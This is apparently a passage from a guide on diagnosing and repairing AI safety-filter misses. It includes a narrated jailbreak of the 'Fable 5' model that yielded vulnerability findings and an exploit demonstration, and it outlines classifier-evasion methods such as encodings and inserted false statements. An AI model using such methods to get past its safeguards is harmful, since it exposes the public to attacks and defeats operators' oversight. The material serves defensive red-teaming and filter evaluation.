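2. Find which layer failed.
3. Judge how much harm the gap makes possible.
4. Choose a repair that fits the cause.
5. Check whether the repair blocks harmless answers or opens other gaps.
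6. Keep the case as a permanent test.

If the gap is severe, the operator may need a temporary measure before finishing the diagnosis, such as switching off the affected feature.

### Finding the cause

To reproduce a miss, the tester needs the request, the answer, the filter's score and threshold, and the versions of the model and filter. Resending the request many times shows how often the miss occurs. Running the saved answer through the filter shows whether the filter misjudges it or something went wrong elsewhere in the system.

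Some apparent misses are not the filter's mistakes. Lenin and colleagues examined 3,107 apparent errors by an intermediate version of HaloGuard on benchmarks and found that about two thirds were genuine. In 19% of cases the benchmark's label was wrong, and in 18% the benchmark and the filter followed different policies (a few errors had two causes). Training the filter to match the benchmark in those cases would have made it worse.

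Lenin and colleagues also have a rule for deciding which layer to repair. Every week, outside testers spend four days attacking an AI agent protected by an input filter and an output filter, and the developers spend the next three days retraining. If a successful request broke the written policy and the input filter could have recognised it, the case goes into that filter's training data. Otherwise it goes to the output filter. This rule determines which filter to retrain, but the score of the missed answer gives a better idea of what went wrong. Suppose the filter blocks anything above 0.70:

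| Score of the missed answer | Likely cause | Where to look for a repair |
|---|---|---|
| None | The filter never received the text | The software that sends text to the filter |
| 0.66 | The filter found signs of harm, but too few | The threshold or the training data |
| 0.02 | The filter read the text as harmless | Training data, a decoding step or more context |
| 0.95 | The filter flagged the text, but the service showed it anyway | The software that stops the answer |

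An earlier HaloGuard model missed some harmful answers that opened with a refusal and some in which the harm came after a long harmless passage. To address these gaps, the developers added training examples for answers that open with a refusal and changed which parts of long answers the filter scores.

### The Fable 5 bypass

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with filters meant to block the hacking abilities it shares with the restricted Mythos 5. Within days, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about another subject, and they encouraged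 him to tell the treasury secretary.

The next day, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic could have avoided the export controls. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes a source familiar with the government's thinking who believed that a repair or a pause would have prevented them. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive had refused to do either, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the government gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw the models, without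 providing details of the threat. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to the company denies that it ever refused to fix a problem.

The government may have had concerns besides the bypass. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports that officials also worried about Chinese access to Mythos. Anthropic told Semafor that the White House had not raised that concern in their talks about the bypass.

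Accounts also differ on how serious the bypass was. Fox Business, reporting the administration's concerns, describes it as giving access to the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic tested this by giving the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed no ability unique to Mythos.

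Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, reached a similar conclusion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used code with publicly known flaws and code in which they had planted flaws. She considers what the model did ordinary defensive work. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that dozens of security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls.

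This evidence shows that the outputs in Amazon's report gave an attacker little new. It is weaker evidence about what else the bypass could have produced, because tasks that Haiku can complete are too easy to reveal abilities that only Mythos has. A better test would use the bypass on tasks that Mythos can complete with its safeguards off but weaker models can't. If Fable completed most of them, the government's description would be right. Anthropic's account doesn't describe such a test.

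Anthropic's new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, Anthropic expects any information the model gives to be too vague to help an attacker. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable became available again the next day.

The 99% figure applies to only one technique. Anthropic doesn't report how many attempts it made, how the classifier handles variants, or how many more harmless coding requests the classifier flags. Moussouris argues in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that these false positives affect the people the model should help, since coding and debugging are defenders' daily work.

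### What a safety margin does

Anthropic describes the Amazon finding as a bypass that reached only the safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that its filters block as a precaution. To see how the margin works, suppose a filter scores requests from 0 to 100, harmful ones normally score at least 80, and a bypass lowers any score by 15 points.

| Request | Filter that blocks from 80 | Filter that blocks from 60 |
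|---|---|---|
| Harmless, scores 70 | Passes | Blocked |
| The same request with the bypass, scores 55 | Passes | Passes |
| Harmful, scores 85 | Blocked | Blocked |
| The same request with the bypass, scores 70 | Passes | Blocked |

With the 20-point margin, the bypass lets through a harmless request but not the harmful one. The margin is no help against a bypass that lowers scores by 60 points, for example by putting the text in a form the filter can't read.

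A wide margin also means that more of the bypasses people find will be harmless. The number of reported jailbreaks is therefore a poor way to compare two services, because the stricter one may have more jailbreaks and still release a smaller amount of harmful material.

In July, Anthropic published the categories its cybersecurity filters use. The filters are meant to completely block attacks such as ransomware and riskier professional work such as penetration testing. They also block a large fraction of lower-risk work, which makes up most of the safety margin. They are not meant to block ordinary debugging or patching, but sometimes do because of that margin.

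Finding vulnerabilities can be classed as higher-risk or lower-risk, depending on whether other widely available models could find the same flaw. As those models improve, the correct label for the same request can change, so Anthropic will have to keep updating its training examples and tests.

Honest users noticed the margin immediately. A reporter for Understanding AI asked Fable "What is protein?" the day after its release, and the service switched to a weaker model. Within days, the same question got a normal answer. According to the experts' open letter, security workers joked on launch day about Fable's refusals of basic defensive tasks. These complaints show that the filters blocked plainly harmless requests, but not how often.

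Fable launched with almost all biology questions blocked. After the August update, switches to a weaker model on biology questions fell by about 85% in Anthropic's testing. Anthropic doesn't say how often these switches happened before the update, so the remaining rate could still be high or very low.

The 85% figure also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from making the filter more accurate and how much from making it more lenient. Anthropic says it checked that the new filter still generally catches harmful and dual-use research, but doesn't report the miss rates before and after the change, which would answer this. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, so professional biologists gained much less than people asking about their lab results.

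### Scoring how serious a gap is

Anthropic's proposed Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0, which is informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The scale has four axes:

- **Capability gain** measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available. If the gain is zero, scoring stops and the result is CJS-0.
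- **Breadth** measures how many different targets or kinds of attack the technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation** measures how little work and skill with AI models someone who already knows the technique needs to turn it into an attack.
- **Discoverability** measures how easily an attacker could learn the technique. A public one gets the full score, and one that a trusted researcher keeps confidential can get zero.

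The four scores add up to an initial level. Reviewers can raise it, for example if there is no quick repair, but they can't lower it. Among the examples in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026), a public prompt that disables a model's safeguards across many kinds of attack gets CJS-4, and help with a database attack found in common tutorials gets CJS-0.

Now suppose that a filter misses exploit code written in one rarely used programming language, and that the model seldom refuses to write it. An operator might score the gap like this:

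| Axis | What the tester found | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Some of the code goes beyond public tools, but an expert has to work out which versions run | Medium |
| Breadth | It works for many kinds of attack, but only on systems that run this language | Medium |
| Ease of weaponisation | The user only has to name the language | High |
| Discoverability | An internal team found the gap after months of work and told nobody else | Low |

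The total would probably fall in the middle of the scale. If someone posted the gap online, the discoverability score would rise to its maximum even though the filter hadn't changed. If a free model could write the same code equally well, the capability gain would be zero and the gap would drop to CJS-0. Anthropic gives the similar example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw before its disclosure in December 2021 would have been serious, but every scanner now detects the flaw. An operator should therefore rescore open gaps whenever a technique spreads or other models improve.

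Because the scores are added, a bypass that gives attackers very little can still get a high total if it is public, easy to use and works on many targets. The rule about zero gain doesn't help if the gain is slightly above zero, and reviewers can't lower the result, so it makes sense to report all four scores with the total.

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes a scale that also measures depth, or whether a jailbreak works for one message, a whole conversation or a long task by an agent. Depth can change quickly. CNAS reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to agent tasks within days. CNAS also wants US government agencies to reproduce reported jailbreaks and test them on other models. Such testing would have helped in June, when the main evidence that the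 bypass was minor came from the company whose product was at stake.

### Comparing the repairs

A repair generalises if it stops harmful answers other than those used to design it. The five main options differ greatly in how well they generalise.

| Repair | What else it is likely to catch | Main drawback | What would show that it generalises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the threshold | Other harmful answers that scored just below the old threshold | More false positives on every subject | Fewer misses on a separate set of harmful answers |
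| Add training data | Similar cases, if the examples are varied enough | The filter may learn the examples' style | Fewer misses on variants written by other people |
| Add a decoding step | Any subject written in the same encoding | Delay, and no help with other encodings | Fewer misses on new subjects and slightly different versions of the encoding |
| Block a whole category | Most harmful answers on that subject | Honest users lose the subject too | Fewer misses when wording and format vary |
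| Restrict access to verified users | Any technique, when an outsider tries it | Excludes honest people who can't qualify | Outsiders fail to get or borrow an account |

Lowering the threshold is the quickest repair, and an operator can estimate its effect from answers the filter has already scored. Suppose the filter missed a harmful answer that scored 0.66, and the operator considers lowering the threshold from 0.70 to 0.65. If 8 of 300 harmful answers and 60 of 20,000 harmless ones score between those values, the miss rate will fall by 2.7 percentage points and the false-positive rate will rise by 0.3 points. A service that aims to block only 0.1% of harmless answers couldn't accept that increase. If the missed answer had scored 0.02, a threshold low enough to catch it would block a large amount of harmless text.

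New training data can improve the filter more generally, or it can improve it only on the test for the gap being repaired. In an early attempt to stop HaloGuard from judging the request instead of the answer, Lenin and colleagues raised its accuracy on held-out pairs of answers from 13.9% to 88%, but its average score on six public benchmarks rose by only 0.16 points. They attribute part of the difference to using different models to write the safe and harmful examples, which let the filter tell them apart by writing style.

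A slightly changed attack can still get past a narrow patch. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that government testers found certain false statements that, when inserted into a conversation, could stop early classifiers from detecting harm. Anthropic patched the problem. Blocking one particular phrase would leave the cause in place, so a tester checking such a patch should try other false statements with the same purpose.

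A decoding step works on any subject. It is the best choice when the filter catches the plain version of an answer but misses the encoded one.

**Blocking a whole category** means the filter only has to recognise the subject, as Fable's first biology filter did, without separating harmful answers from harmless ones. The filter can still fail if coded wording or an unfamiliar language hides the subject.

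**Restricting access** is the only option in the table that directly addresses the problem of defenders and attackers sending identical requests. Anthropic plans to block riskier security work on Fable until it can better limit access to trusted users. Its Life Sciences Verification Program already gives verified professionals more permissive biology safeguards. But verification doesn't make the filter better at detecting harm, and it fails if an outsider gains access. Tom's Hardware reports that in April, unauthorised people reached Mythos using information from a data breach. The operator therefore still has to monitor verified accounts.

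Operators can combine these repairs. They might lower the threshold for one subject on the day a gap is reported, train a better filter over the next two weeks, and then restore the old threshold.

### Checking the repair and keeping the case

To find out whether a repair generalises, the tester should set aside some variants of the reported case before anyone starts work on the repair. If the repaired filter then blocks 99% of repetitions of the original case, 60% of the variants set aside, and none of the attempts by a new red team that knows about the repair, the operator has fixed the reported case but only part of the gap. People who adapt their attempts can still exploit the rest.

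The tester should also run the old and new filters on the same harmless answers and read those whose verdict changed. For a coding filter, these should include plenty of ordinary debugging and patching, because a general sample of traffic could hide a large increase in false positives there. The results for HaloGuard's main repair show how uneven the effects can be:

| Benchmark | Harmful missed, before and after | Harmless flagged, before and after |
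|---|---|---|
| XSTest-Response | 14.1% → 6.4% | 14.1% → 5.4% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 23.9% → 7.9% | 27.7% → 27.0% |
| WildGuardTest | 28.7% → 30.1% | 14.1% → 4.9% |

On Aegis 2.0, the repair removed two thirds of the misses and almost none of the false positives. On WildGuardTest, it removed about two thirds of the false positives, but misses rose slightly. If an operator's traffic resembles WildGuardTest, the new filter would annoy fewer users with false positives but catch no more harmful content.

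Once the repair passes, the operator should keep the case as a regression test and run it after every change. A gap can return after retraining, a change of model, system prompt or threshold, or an update to the software that sends text to the filter. The operator needs to run the filter on saved answers to see whether its decisions have changed, and also send the original requests to the live service, which may now produce different answers.

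A perfect score on these tests is not evidence of a low overall miss rate, because the developers have already repaired every case in them and may have trained the filter on some. Testers should keep adding new variants that the developers have not used to repair or train the filter.

A test's correct result can also change when the policy changes. A test written in June to check that Fable blocked a question about lab results would have been wrong after the August update. Repaired false positives belong in the collection as well. For example, "What is protein?" would be a good permanent test for any future biology filter, which should let the question through.
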